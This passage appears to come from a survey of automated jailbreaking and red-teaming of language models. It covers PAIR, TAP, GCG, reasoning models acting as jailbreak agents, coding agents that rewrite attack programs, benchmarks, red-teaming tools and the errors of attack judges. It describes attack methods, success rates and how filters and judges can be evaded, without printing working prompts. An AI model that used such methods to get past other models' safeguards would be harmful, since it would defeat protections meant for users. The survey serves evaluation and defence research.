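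*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extends this loop with a method called Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). The attacker model writes four variations of each prompt instead of one. An evaluator model discards any that have drifted from the goal, and the program sends the rest to the target. The evaluator then scores the target's replies from 1 to 10. If none gets a 10, the program keeps the ten best prompts and branches again from those, for up to ten rounds. PAIR is the special case of TAP with no branching or pruning.

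The table shows Mehrotra and colleagues' results on 50 goals, with GPT-4 as the judge. The number of queries is an average over all goals, including the failures.

| Target | PAIR: goals reached | PAIR: queries | TAP: goals reached | TAP: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 94% | 14.7 | 98% | 11.8 |
| Llama 2-7B | 0% | 60.0 | 4% | 66.4 |
| GPT-4 | 60% | 39.6 | 90% | 28.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% | 47.1 | 84% | 22.5 |
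| GPT-4o | 78% | 40.3 | 94% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 55.0 | 60% | 116.2 |

Mehrotra and colleagues also removed each new part in turn and attacked GPT-4 Turbo again. Without branching, the success rate fell from 84% to 48%, even though they repeated the smaller search 40 times per goal to compensate. Without pruning, which was meant to save queries, the number of queries more than doubled, to 55.4. The success rate also fell, to 72%, probably because the program still kept only ten prompts per round, and off-topic prompts could crowd out the useful ones.

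TAP needs more computation than its query counts suggest, because they include only messages to the target. TAP also runs the attacker and evaluator models, often on prompts that it then discards. A low count still matters to someone attacking a commercial service, which may charge for each message or detect a long series of suspicious ones.

Prompts written by a language model also read more like ordinary text than GCG's strings do, so they pass more easily through a perplexity filter, which blocks text that a language model rates as very improbable. In JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues took attacks that had worked on an unprotected Vicuna-13B and sent them again through such a filter. The filter cut GCG's success rate from 80% to 3% and left PAIR's at 69%. They didn't adapt the attacks to the filter, so 3% is a lower bound on what GCG could achieve against it. Reading the weights gave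 GCG an advantage on Llama 2-7B, which refused almost all other attacks. In the comparison by Mehrotra and colleagues, GCG reached 54% of goals on that model and TAP reached 4%.

### Shared goals and shared judges

By the middle of 2024, three papers had reported different success rates for PAIR against GPT-4. The PAIR paper reported 48%, Mehrotra and colleagues 60%, and JailbreakBench 34%. The 60% came from different goals and an older version of GPT-4. The other two figures came from the same 100 goals, GPT-4 version, attacker model and number of streams, and the clearest difference between them was the judge. JailbreakBench wasn't simply stricter, because it reported a higher success rate for PAIR on GPT-3.5, at 71% compared with 51% in the PAIR paper.

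In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) counted at least nine separate ways of testing attacks in earlier papers. They also found that researchers had overlooked one cause of disagreement, the length at which a tester cuts off the target's reply. This could change the measured success rate by up to 30% when the judge searched for set phrases. A model may comply at first and refuse a sentence later, or the reverse, and a short excerpt doesn't show the change.

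HarmBench fixes the length of the target models' answers at 512 tokens and uses the same goals and the same judge for every attack. It has 510 goals, 110 of which involve an image. An attack produces prompts for each goal, the target models answer them, and a classifier that Mazeika and colleagues trained for the purpose judges whether each answer is a clear attempt at the goal. Poor attempts also count, because otherwise a weak model would look safe merely because it writes computer code that doesn't run.

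Researchers can end up tuning an attack to the benchmark. Mazeika and colleagues found that several earlier papers had measured success with the same judge that the attack was tuned to satisfy. Their benchmark, HarmBench, keeps 410 goals for the final test and provides 100 for development. They also found that many judges from earlier papers failed on awkward cases, such as replies that refuse and then comply, harmless paragraphs on random subjects, and harmful text unrelated to the goal.

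Mazeika and colleagues compared 18 attack methods on 33 models. Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, but no attack worked well on all of them. Larger models within a family were no more robust than smaller ones, while robustness differed a good deal between families, which suggests that it depends on training rather than size. The researchers also trained a model to refuse GCG's attacks, continually updating the pool of attacks as it learned. GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time against this model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2-7B. The improvement was smaller against PAIR and TAP, whose prompts look nothing like GCG's strings, so training a model against one kind of search doesn't guarantee that it will resist another.

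A successful attack in a benchmark doesn't necessarily give anyone new information. One HarmBench researcher searched Google for ten minutes on each of 20 goals from two older collections and could fulfil about half without a language model. The same method fulfilled none of the HarmBench goals that come with specific background material, such as a description of a particular person.

JailbreakBench is smaller, with 100 harmful goals, but stores more. It keeps the prompts, replies, verdicts and query counts of each submitted attack so that other researchers can check the results or try the same prompts on another model. To choose a judge, Chao and colleagues had three experts label 200 attempted jailbreaks and added 100 harmless exchanges. A list of refusal phrases matched the human labels 56.0% of the time and wrongly flagged 64.2% of the harmless exchanges. Llama 3-70B, an open model given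 written instructions, matched the labels 90.7% of the time. The benchmark uses it for that reason and because, unlike a commercial model, it will not change without notice. Attackers are not allowed to use this judge to guide their own search.

JailbreakBench also pairs every harmful goal with a harmless request on the same subject. Vicuna-13B refused 9% of these harmless requests and Llama 2-7B refused more than 60%, so some of Llama 2's apparent resistance to attacks was a general unwillingness to answer. On Llama 2, GCG succeeded on 3% of the harmful goals and PAIR on none, but a method that combined a hand-made template with random changes succeeded on 90%. A tester with only GCG and PAIR would have thought the model nearly safe.

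### How recent models fare

Older success rates no longer hold for the leading models. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports new measurements of GCG, in which a single try still succeeded 97.00% of the time on Vicuna and 98.33% on GPT-3.5, but only 12.67% on GPT-4o and 1.33% on Claude Sonnet 4, which dates from 2025. Success rates have similarly fallen for attacks on agents. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that GCG injections developed on open models worked less than 1% of the time on GPT-5. TAP transferred to other models considerably better.

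The most extensive test of PAIR and TAP on recent models is Franco (2026), *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. It tested three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful goals, ranging from computer crime to financial advice. The attacker was an open model that would not refuse to write attacks. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the reply as harmful.

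TAP succeeded on 8.52% of goals against Claude Opus 4.8, 5.02% against Claude Fable 5 and 8.75% against Fable 5.1. PAIR succeeded on 7.66% against Opus 4.8 and 4.70% against Fable 5, where Franco tested only about half of the subject areas. Most successes came in the first or second round of revision. Both programs still find working attacks on models whose developers have known about these methods for years. TAP's rates can't be compared directly with its 60% against Claude 3 Opus, because the newer tests used different goals, stricter judges and a much smaller search tree.

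Fixed templates and encodings, the kind of attack a simple scanner sends, did far worse. They worked in 0.17% of almost 47,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% of the same number on Fable 5. A scan using only these prompts would have made both models look almost invulnerable.

The newest model, Fable 5.1, was not the most robust, but the comparison is imperfect because Franco used a newer attacker model against it. Part of the difference between the two older models came from how often they replied. Opus 4.8 replied to 91.0% of TAP's attempts and Fable 5 to 56.1%. Among the attempts that got a reply, TAP's success rates were almost the same, at 10.1% against Opus 4.8 and 9.7% against Fable 5.

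Franco's judges also rejected many apparent successes. PAIR guides its search with its own scorer, and the judges confirmed only 15.5% of the attacks on Opus 4.8 that this scorer had flagged. A search that stops at the first high score will sometimes stop at a failed attack that the scorer misjudged, and this becomes more likely the longer the search runs against a strong model.

Finding an attack that works on one goal is also much less significant than finding a universal jailbreak, which works on most requests in a subject area. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counted an attack as universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. Its two search methods found many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

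### Reasoning models as attackers

In PAIR and TAP, a program controls when the attacker model writes, when it revises and what it keeps. A reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, can plan some of this by itself. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (*Nature Communications*, 2026), Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver gave four such models one set of written instructions and a harmful goal, then left them to talk to a target. The attackers were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B, which are general-purpose models, unlike dedicated attackers such as OpenAI's GPT-Red.

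Each attacker tried 70 goals on nine targets in ten-turn conversations. Unlike in PAIR, the target could see the whole conversation, so the attacker could build on earlier answers. Three judge models scored each reply from 0 to 5. Only a 5, given for instructions detailed enough for a layperson to follow, counted as success.

The headline success rate of 97.14% means that for 68 of the 70 goals, at least one attacker got at least one target to give a top-scoring reply. Each goal had 360 chances, with ten replies in each of 36 pairings of attacker and target. The share of individual replies that got the top score was far lower, ranging from 2.31% for goals about drugs to 7.89% for goals about cybercrime.

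In a 2025 preprint by Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, DeepSeek-R1 was the attacker that achieved 90% of the 70 goals against at least one target, while Qwen3 235B achieved 12.86%. Attacks succeeded on 90% of the goals against DeepSeek-V3, 61.43% against GPT-4o, and two of the 70 against Claude 4 Sonnet. With so few goals, the margins are wide, and the 95% confidence interval for Claude 4 Sonnet runs from 0.8% to 9.8%.

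Two control experiments support the claim that the conversations caused the failures. When Hagendorff and colleagues put the harmful requests to the targets directly, no target gave a top-scoring reply to more than 4.28% of them. They then used DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, as the attacker on some of the goals, with the same instructions, and only four of 900 replies got the top score. They conclude that reasoning is essential to the attack.

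That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The control used only one non-reasoning model, and PAIR and TAP had succeeded with non-reasoning attackers by giving them more structure. Reasoning wasn't sufficient either, since Qwen3 235B often told the target what it was planning, or became confused about its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. The study does provide good evidence that some ordinary reasoning models can attack other models without a specially built search program.

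The targets were also easier to defend than the headline result suggests. Hagendorff and colleagues added an instruction to every message telling the target to refuse if anything earlier in the conversation had pushed towards harm. With DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker, only five of 900 replies then got the top score. They did not measure how many harmless conversations the instruction would disrupt.

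An attacking model's success depends on both its own capability and the target's. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Attackers that scored higher on the social-science questions of a general knowledge test also tended to be more successful, which fits the idea that these attacks depend on persuasion.

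If that pattern holds for the newest models, the results from the small open attackers in Franco's study probably understate what a stronger attacker could do. Testers at leading companies would also have an advantage over most outsiders, because they can use their best models as attackers before anyone else can.

### Searching for the attack program

All these methods search for words using a procedure that people designed. *AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) lets an AI coding agent revise the procedure. The agent is given a file containing a complete attack program, which decides what kinds of prompt to write, for which target, and how to combine techniques. The agent reads the results of the last run, forms a hypothesis about why attacks failed, and edits the program. A separate program, which the agent cannot change, runs the new version for a fixed time and scores it. If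 the score rises, the edit stays. Otherwise, the agent restores the previous version. The agent also keeps notes on what it has tried.

The score is

S = 0.6s + 0.1(d + n + c + t),

where s is the ASR per attempt according to a majority of three judge models. The other terms reward variety: d measures how much the prompts differ from each other, n is the share that don't closely resemble prompts from the last three cycles, c is the share of harm categories with at least three successes, and t is the share of targets with at least one. Without such terms, the search might settle on one trick, as Perez and colleagues' attacker model did with its questions about being invisible.

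Gautam and colleagues tested whether the freedom to rewrite the program mattered by running three versions of the agent against GPT-4.1 for 30 cycles each. Over the last part of the run, the agent averaged a 46% success rate when it could change only numbers (such as how often to use each technique), 64% when it could also add new written techniques, and 79% when it could change anything. The best single cycles of the last two versions were nearly equal, at 83% and 85%, so full freedom mainly helped the agent keep finding attacks after its earlier ideas had become repetitive. The experiment covered only one target, an older model.

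Gautam and colleagues then used the full version to build two collections of 200 prompts, for about $116 in fees. The agent developed the first against four moderately protected models and the second against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and o4-mini. On five models not used in the search, the first collection succeeded 40.0% of the time and the second 35.7%, compared with 23.0% for the best existing collection.

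Success rates varied widely between models. The first collection succeeded 88% of the time on GPT-4.1-mini but only 3% on GPT-5.2. The second did better on the stronger models, but reached only 8.5% on GPT-5.2 and 12.2% on GPT-5.4, even after the agent had practiced on GPT-5.4 for 150 cycles. Older collections hardly worked on these models, with the best reaching 1.4% on GPT-5.4, so the agent had found new attacks, though not reliable ones. When the researchers resent prompts that had worked, only about 29% worked again on GPT-5.4 and 43% on o4-mini.

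The comparison also favours AutoRISE in two ways. Its collections contain only prompts that had already worked on some model, while some rival collections, such as HarmBench, contain goals for an attack to pursue but no attacks. The same three judges also guided the search and measured the final result, a practice Mazeika and colleagues had warned against. Gautam and colleagues checked their judges against 1,100 human-labelled exchanges and found an average F1 of 88.2%, but that doesn't rule out errors on the unusual prompts that an agent invents.

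Agents can improve white-box methods in a similar way. In *Claudini* (2026), coding agents with access to more than 30 published attack methods devised new ones that outperformed them.

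## How many tools there are: catalogues, repositories and acquisitions

There are many more tools for attacking language models now than in 2023, but there is no agreed total. Lists compiled since mid-2025 contain between 14 and 43 tools, and they differ mostly because their compilers included different kinds of product. Individual projects provide better evidence of growth, since public records show when each one began and how much attention it has attracted.

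### From 2023 to late 2026

Open-source developers usually keep their code in a repository on GitHub, a website that publishes each project's history. garak's repository dates from 10 May 2023, according to the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms. Leon Derczynski, a professor at the IT University of Copenhagen, wrote garak during a sabbatical and released the first version on 13 June.

Ecosyste.ms dates Promptfoo's repository to 28 April 2023, twelve days before garak's, but Promptfoo doesn't seem to have started as a security tool. The short project description in Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / promptfoo / promptfoo*, from about May 2024, covers testing prompt quality and doesn't mention attacks. By March 2025 the description included red teaming and vulnerability scanning. Ecosyste.ms dates PyRIT's repository to December 2023, and Microsoft announced the tool in February 2024.

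| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April and May 2023 | Repositories for Promptfoo and garak appear |
| 13 June 2023 | Derczynski releases garak |
| February 2024 | Microsoft announces PyRIT |
| 2024 | Researchers publish HarmBench, JailbreakBench and AgentDojo |
| November 2024 | garak moves to NVIDIA's GitHub account |
| November 2025 | Zscaler announces its purchase of SPLX |
| March 2026 | OpenAI announces its purchase of Promptfoo |
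| April 2026 | OWASP publishes its first separate guide to red-teaming products |
| July 2026 | Microsoft releases PyRIT 1.0 |
| August 2026 | Anaconda announces its purchase of Enkrypt AI |
| November 2026 | CrowdStrike agrees to buy Dreadnode |
| December 2026 | garak reaches version 0.18.0 and PyRIT 1.2.1 |

### Stars on GitHub

GitHub users can star a repository to bookmark it and show approval. The latest full set of star counts is in Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), a comparison that took its figures from GitHub on 9 November. Kaplan, Warnecke and Archibald (2026) recorded several earlier counts for the same projects while assembling a bundle of testing tools for the software company Databricks. Their paper, *BLACKICE*, first appeared in October 2025. Star History's *promptfoo/promptfoo* gives a figure for August 2026, and Trendshift's *Tencent/AI-Infra-Guard*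 reproduces social media posts that mention the Tencent tool's stars.

| Project | Date | Stars | New stars per day since the previous reading | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 24 March 2024 | 736 | | Ecosyste.ms |
| garak | 11 May 2025 | 4,420 | 9 | Ecosyste.ms |
| garak | 9 November 2026 | 9,967 | 10 | Agent Security Index |
| Promptfoo | About May 2024 | 2,981 | | Ecosyste.ms |
| Promptfoo | 8 March 2025 | 5,756 | About 9 | Ecosyste.ms |
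| Promptfoo | About October 2025 | 8,600 | About 13 | Kaplan and colleagues |
| Promptfoo | 17 August 2026 | 24,300 | About 51 | Star History |
| Promptfoo | 9 November 2026 | 26,998 | 32 | Agent Security Index |
| PyRIT | About May 2024 | 1,314 | | Ecosyste.ms |
| PyRIT | 5 September 2025 | 2,851 | About 3 | Ecosyste.ms |
| PyRIT | 9 November 2026 | 4,777 | 4 | Agent Security Index |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 20 May 2026 | 3,700 | | Trendshift |
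| AI-Infra-Guard | 29 August 2026 | 6,000 | About 23 | Trendshift |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 9 November 2026 | 7,447 | About 20 | Agent Security Index |

The November figures fit the daily records. AI-Infra-Guard gained 167 stars over the following two weeks, which would bring its total to 7,614, and Trendshift showed 7.6k on 23 November.

Few people take a star back, so totals rise even when interest is flat, and the daily rate of new stars is more informative. garak gained about nine stars a day in the first 14 months of the table and ten a day in the next 18, although its total grew sixfold in the first period and only a little more than doubled in the second. Trendshift's *NVIDIA/garak* shows 769 new stars in the 61 days to 16 November 2026, or nearly 13 a day. Interest in garak has therefore grown slowly.

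Promptfoo's rise was much steeper, probably in part because of news about the company. OpenAI announced on 9 March 2026 that it was buying the company, and the next day Promptfoo was first on GitHub's list of trending TypeScript projects. Skila, a directory of repositories, listed it with 16,400 stars shortly after 12 March. According to beam's *Is promptfoo/promptfoo still actively maintained?* (2026), it had 21,316 by late May, a gain of roughly 70 a day. The rate then fell by about half but stayed well above its 2025 level.

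Six of the tools in the Databricks bundle also appear in the November 2026 comparison: Promptfoo, garak, PyRIT, Giskard, FuzzyAI and promptmap. Together they had about 24,300 stars in the first set of readings and 50,586 in the second. Promptfoo accounts for 70% of the increase. The star count of Giskard, a testing library from a company of the same name, grew by only about a fifth.

### Why the catalogues disagree

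The totals of attack tools below depend on whether the compiler of each list included commercial services, research benchmarks and programs that merely help a person write prompts.

| Catalogue | Date | Tools | What the compilers included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yee | August 2025 | 24 | Tools for red teaming and related evaluation, plus aids for testers |
| Kaplan and colleagues | October 2025 | 14 | Widely used open-source tools, some for older kinds of AI |
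| CybersecTools | June 2026 | 43 | Mostly products for sale to companies |
| Mindgard | September 2026 | 41 | Commercial, open-source and research tools |
| Agent Security Index | November 2026 | 16 | Ten open-source tools and six commercial platforms |

Yee (2025) maintains a spreadsheet that appears to be the working catalogue behind CSET's survey of 23 tools. It classes ten of its 24 entries as red-teaming tools, eight as general evaluation tools and six as aids that run no tests themselves (CSET counted five). The general tools include software for measuring unfairness in statistical models and for explaining their decisions. The aids include two collections of prompts and a program that protects applications. One of the ten red-teaming tools, CleverHans, is a library of attacks mainly on older AI systems. That leaves about nine programs specifically for attacking language models, though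 general frameworks such as Inspect can do the same work.

CybersecTools has almost twice as many entries as Yee's catalogue, but only three of its entries are free. Its readers are security managers looking for products to buy. Mindgard's *41 Best AI Red Teaming Tools* (2026) lists a similar number of tools but a different mix, and Mindgard sells one of them. Adding the catalogues' totals together would count the best-known tools several times.

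OWASP, a nonprofit best known for its lists of software security risks, takes a third approach. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *AI Security Solutions Landscape for Agentic AI Q2 2026* (2026) covers open-source and commercial products, grouped by the stage of development at which a company would use them, and draws on suggestions from industry and the wider community. The project also keeps an online directory that lists the research benchmark HarmBench alongside commercial protection services and an open-source program for testing an application's instructions.

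The 2025 landscape listed in OWASP GenAI Security Project's *AI Security Solutions Initiative* covered applications built on language models. In spring 2026 OWASP had three landscapes, covering those applications, agents and red teaming. Modalavalasa (2026), in *OWASP Q2 2026 AI Update*, confirms that the red-teaming landscape was the first separate one for that category. Modalavalasa works for Straiker, a security company that appears in all three. The new landscape is good evidence that red teaming has become a recognised product category, but OWASP could have created it by sorting existing products differently.

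The catalogue run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has the broadest scope. It covers tools meant to make AI fair, transparent, explainable or secure, so its total number of entries would be of little use for counting attack tools. It includes garak, by Derczynski and colleagues, and HarmBench, by Mazeika and colleagues. The OECD neither vets nor endorses the entries. It invites users to describe how they have used each tool, but the garak entry has no such descriptions, although companies and researchers have published garak results elsewhere.

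The lists agree much more closely on the leading open-source tools than on the total number of tools. The six tools that appear in both the Databricks bundle and Agent Security Index are also in Yee's spreadsheet. Eight of the ten open-source tools in the November 2026 comparison were already there in August 2025, and the exceptions were AI-Infra-Guard and DeepTeam, a Python library for testing models and agents. So the leading projects have mostly grown rather than been replaced. New arrivals are easier to find among small projects. Alongside the better-known tools, Trendshift lists many similar ones, often with fewer than a hundred stars.

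### Who has been buying the developers

Large companies have bought several firms that test AI systems, which suggests that the buyers expect customers to pay for such tests. Zscaler, which sells network security, announced on 3 November 2025 that it would buy SPLX, which tests AI assistants and agents (Agent Security Index). OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), which SPLX had sponsored, also names Zscaler as the buyer.

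OpenAI (2026) announced the Promptfoo purchase and planned to build the software into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents. It did not disclose the price. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo*, investors had put more than $23 million into Promptfoo, which was reportedly valued at $86 million after a funding round in July 2025.

Two more deals followed, according to Agent Security Index. On 4 August 2026, Anaconda, which distributes software for Python programmers, announced that it would buy Enkrypt AI, a company that sells red teaming and protection for agents. On 3 November, the security company CrowdStrike signed an agreement to buy Dreadnode, whose platform offers more than 70 attack strategies. That deal had not closed by 9 November. A social media post reproduced in Trendshift's *promptfoo/promptfoo* cites the *Wall Street Journal*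 for a combined price of $495 million for Dreadnode and Fiddler, which monitors deployed agents.

The acquisitions extend beyond red teaming. OWASP's March 2026 announcement lists four other former sponsors that larger companies had acquired: Pangea (bought by CrowdStrike), Calypso AI (F5), Lakera (Check Point) and Prompt Security (SentinelOne). Some of these firms are better known for blocking attacks than for carrying them out. OWASP presents the purchases as a sign of its own influence on the market, but the buyers may simply have wanted the products and staff.

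SecurityWeek counted 13 cybersecurity deals involving AI companies in 2025, up from eight in 2024. Both counts are small compared with the 426 deals of all kinds it tracked in 2025, and they include AI companies with other specialities. An acquisition doesn't create a new tool, and it can remove one if the buyer absorbs the product into its own platform.

### Can Promptfoo stay independent?

OpenAI now owns Promptfoo, which companies use to compare OpenAI's models with those of its competitors. OpenAI could influence which tests the developers write first, which model generates or judges the attacks by default, and how quickly they add a test for a new weakness found in an OpenAI model. Users might not notice this influence from the attack success rate.

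OpenAI said in its announcement that it would continue building the open-source project alongside the paid features in Frontier. Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, were more specific, writing in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that the software would remain open source and keep supporting many providers and models. Neither announcement describes any arrangement for keeping the tests neutral, such as an outside board or a separate budget.

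The public record since then mostly supports the promises. Promptfoo still uses the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the code, and its documentation still offers side-by-side comparisons of OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers. The developers released a new version on 25 October 2026. If OpenAI abandoned the project or biased the tests, outsiders could keep developing the existing code, but they would have to maintain it themselves. The licence also doesn't oblige OpenAI to put its best new tests in the free version.

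Privacy matters too, because a useful test may require a detailed description of an unreleased product. In March 2025, Promptfoo's documentation said that the program ran entirely on the user's computer. The current documentation says this of "LLM evals", the project's term for its ordinary tests, as distinct from red teaming. The wording may have changed before the sale, but a competitor of OpenAI would have good reason to check what data the red-teaming features send and who receives it.

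Promptfoo is an unusually clear case of a common conflict of interest. Microsoft, which sells AI services, makes PyRIT. NVIDIA makes garak and Tencent makes AI-Infra-Guard, and both companies develop language models. But among the better-known tools, Inspect comes from a government institute and AgentDojo began at a university. A company choosing between models could run the same tests with tools from different owners and read the models' replies wherever the results disagree.

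### The limits of the counts

A star takes one click and doesn't show that anyone ran the program. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, warns that people can inflate star counts. Around May 2024, Ecosyste.ms recorded 1,040 monthly downloads of PyRIT, fewer than its 1,314 stars. Downloads are also a rough measure, because an automated system may download the same package every day and a large team may share a single copy.

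Contributor counts depend on who counts as a contributor. Trendshift lists 322 contributors for Promptfoo, while the Linux Foundation's *LLM Prompt Testing Tools* lists 1,113, probably because the second figure includes people who reported problems or joined discussions without writing code. Stars are given to a whole project, so they don't measure interest in its attack tools alone. Some of Promptfoo's stars must come from developers who only want to check the quality of their prompts, and some of AI-Infra-Guard's from people who want to scan servers.

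Stars can keep accumulating after work on a project has nearly stopped. FuzzyAI, a jailbreak tester from the security company CyberArk, had about 800 stars in the Databricks readings and 1,603 in November 2026, but it was last changed in February. Nobody had changed promptmap, which tests applications for prompt injection, since December 2025. AgentDojo's last release was in October 2025, though its developers made changes until June 2026. Inactivity matters less for a benchmark that researchers want to keep stable than for a scanner that should include the latest attacks.

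Many tools also use the same attacks. NVIDIA's documentation credits a number of garak's probes to earlier projects, including a collection of toxic prompts and a prompt injection framework from 2022. Other developers build on garak. Derczynski and colleagues write on its website that many companies have made successful products with it, and Trendshift lists an open-source scanner from the security group 0din that runs on garak. A company that bought two such products might pay twice for much the same test. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge some overlap among the tools in their own bundle, but they found that each had particular strengths.

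Finally, coding agents have made new tools easier to write. The agents behind AutoRISE and Claudini could already revise or invent attack methods, which is harder than packaging known attacks behind a new interface. Argus, a small open-source project on Trendshift's lists, offers 295 ready-made probes, but that number doesn't show how much the probes differ or how accurately the program judges the replies. Development activity has also become harder to interpret. Promptfoo's developers merged 985 changes in the 61 days to 5 November 2026, about 16 a day, while garak's merged 45 in a similar period. Promptfoo had 23 employees when OpenAI bought it, and some of the changes were probably automatic updates or the work of coding agents.

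## How accurate the tools are: comparison tests and judging errors

To find out whether a scanner's verdicts are right, someone has to read a sample of the target's replies and compare their own verdicts with the scanner's. Researchers first did this for several scanners at once in 2024 and found frequent mistakes in all of them.

### Fujitsu's comparison of four scanners

In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, Brokman, Hofman and colleagues at Fujitsu (2024) tested garak, Giskard, PyRIT and Meta's CyberSecEval, which focuses on insecure and malicious code. The targets were Llama 3 8B, Command R, GPT-4o and Mistral Small, and the four tools supplied about 5,000 attack prompts in total. The researchers then labelled more than 1,000 replies by hand, balanced across attack types, and used the labels to estimate a margin of error for each success rate.

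The ranges in the table cover different types of attack and all four targets.

| Scanner | Prompts | Main kind of judge | Reported success rates | Largest margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 3,947 | String matching | 11% to 82% | 26.4% |
| PyRIT | 330 | Language model | 7% to 45% | 22.7% |
| Giskard | 190 | Language model | 8% to 57% | 15.6% |
| CyberSecEval | 1,008 | Pattern matching | 10% to 51% | 19.8% |

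The worst result came from garak's tests of whether a model would continue biased or offensive text. On Command R, garak reported a 23% success rate with a margin of error of 26.4%. According to Brokman and colleagues, that margin corresponds to a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks.

A comparison of four tools found the language-model judges in PyRIT and Giskard more reliable than the simpler rules in the other two, and ranked PyRIT first. The evidence for its first place is thin because some of the published error margins are implausibly small. One is 0.01% for a set of 310 PyRIT prompts, where a single mistake would be 0.3%. PyRIT's lead over Giskard seems to depend on these values.

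The comparison is out of date because it used version 0.9 of garak and version 0.2 of PyRIT, and both tools have changed a great deal since.

### Later tests of garak and PyRIT

In *When Scanners Lie*, a second Fujitsu team, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), also tested garak, using version 0.13.2. They ran 25 categories of attack against Mistral Small, Command A and GPT-5-mini, which produced about 23,000 pairs of prompt and reply. They then scored the same replies twice, once with garak's built-in judges, 82% of which follow simple rules, and once with the language model Grok 4.1. The two sets of verdicts differed on more than 5% of the replies in 22 categories, and on more than half in six of those.

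To find out which judge was wrong when they disagreed, Erez and colleagues had GPT-5.2 check the replies in those 22 categories without seeing the earlier verdicts. garak's judges agreed with it 72% of the time, and Grok agreed with it 89% of the time. One of the researchers also labelled 200 replies by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them.

Accuracy varied far more than the average suggests. In the tests that ask for malicious software, garak's judges were right 20.7% of the time and Grok 95.3%. In the tests of misleading claims, garak's judges were right only 2.0% of the time. Guessing would score far higher on a yes-or-no question, so the built-in judge probably either gave nearly every reply the same wrong verdict or applied different criteria from those given to GPT-5.2.

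But garak's own judges beat Grok in four of the 22 categories. One tests whether the model repeats text from its training data, and another whether it outputs the standard test signatures that antivirus programs recognise. In both, success means producing a particular string, which a simple rule can check exactly. GPT-5.2 may have understated the rules' accuracy in such cases, since it sometimes counted a partly decoded message as a full success. Replacing only the worst few of garak's judges with Grok raised overall accuracy to 81.9% and added 15 cents to the cost of a scan. Accuracy peaked at 89.9% with 17 replaced, then fell slightly as Grok replaced rules that had been more accurate.

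The best figures for PyRIT come from its developer, Microsoft, whose *Scorer Metrics* compares ten versions of PyRIT's true-or-false judges with human labels. The most accurate version matches the labels 83.3% of the time. It uses GPT-4o only to check whether the target refused, and counts every other reply as a success. Its recall is 95.8%, but its precision is 75.9%, so about a quarter of the successes it reports are false. Another version uses GPT-4o to answer a true-or-false question about the reply itself, and has a precision of 88.7% and a recall of 70.2%. A third uses the same model at the same temperature, presumably with different instructions, and its recall is only 55.0%.

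These differences are enough to change a test's result. The number of successes a judge reports equals the real number multiplied by the judge's recall and divided by its precision. If a set of replies like Microsoft's examples contained 100 real successes, the first judge would report about 126, the second 79 and the third 63.

### Typical errors of each kind of judge

A string-matching judge that looks for refusal phrases will count a refusal in unfamiliar wording as a successful attack. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) gives the example of a model asked for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent. The model instead warned parents to keep detergent away from children. The warning contained no stock refusal phrase, so the judge recorded a successful jailbreak.

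Judges also often mistake successful attacks for failures. In one of Brokman and colleagues' examples, a model replied that it was willing to produce unethical content, and the judge treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal. In another, the target adopted the character the attack asked for, but the judge missed it because the reply left out a colon after the character's name.

A trained classifier's errors depend on what its training labels meant. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, points out that early studies often used classifiers built to detect toxic language. Such a classifier can flag an insult that doesn't answer the attacker's question and miss politely worded instructions for a crime. Classifiers may also be less accurate on text in an unfamiliar style. When Nguyen and colleagues wrapped harmful requests in science fiction, a classifier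 found no successes in 150 combinations of request and model, while a language model with a written rubric found 56. Without human labels, it is impossible to tell how much of the gap was due to classifier errors.

A language model with a rubric can recognise a refusal in any wording, but it can also accept a reply that is on the right subject but doesn't answer the request. In a second example from Davis and colleagues, an attacker asked how to mine cryptocurrency secretly on hacked devices. The target replied in a helpful tone but explained how to investigate a hacked cryptocurrency wallet, and the judge counted this as a success. Song describes the same mistake in PyRIT's early language-model judges, which also missed harmful content when disclaimers and polite wording obscured it.

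The reported success rate also depends on which language model does the judging. Davis and colleagues had three small models judge the same replies to attacks from an improved version of GCG, using the same instructions. The reported rates ranged from 6% to 88%.

They reduced the range to 12 percentage points by changing the question. A language model is given only the reply and infers what request it would answer, ignoring anything the reply merely repeats or refuses. If the magician's chatbot had described the history of coin tricks, the inferred request would be for that history rather than for the secret. The program then writes five decoys, which are similar to the original request but differ in substance. In five comparisons, each with one decoy, a model decides whether the inferred request or the decoy matches the original, or whether neither does. The attack counts as successful only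 if the inferred request is chosen in most of the comparisons. This method rarely reports false successes, but it misses real ones when a harmful reply is too incomplete to reveal the request.

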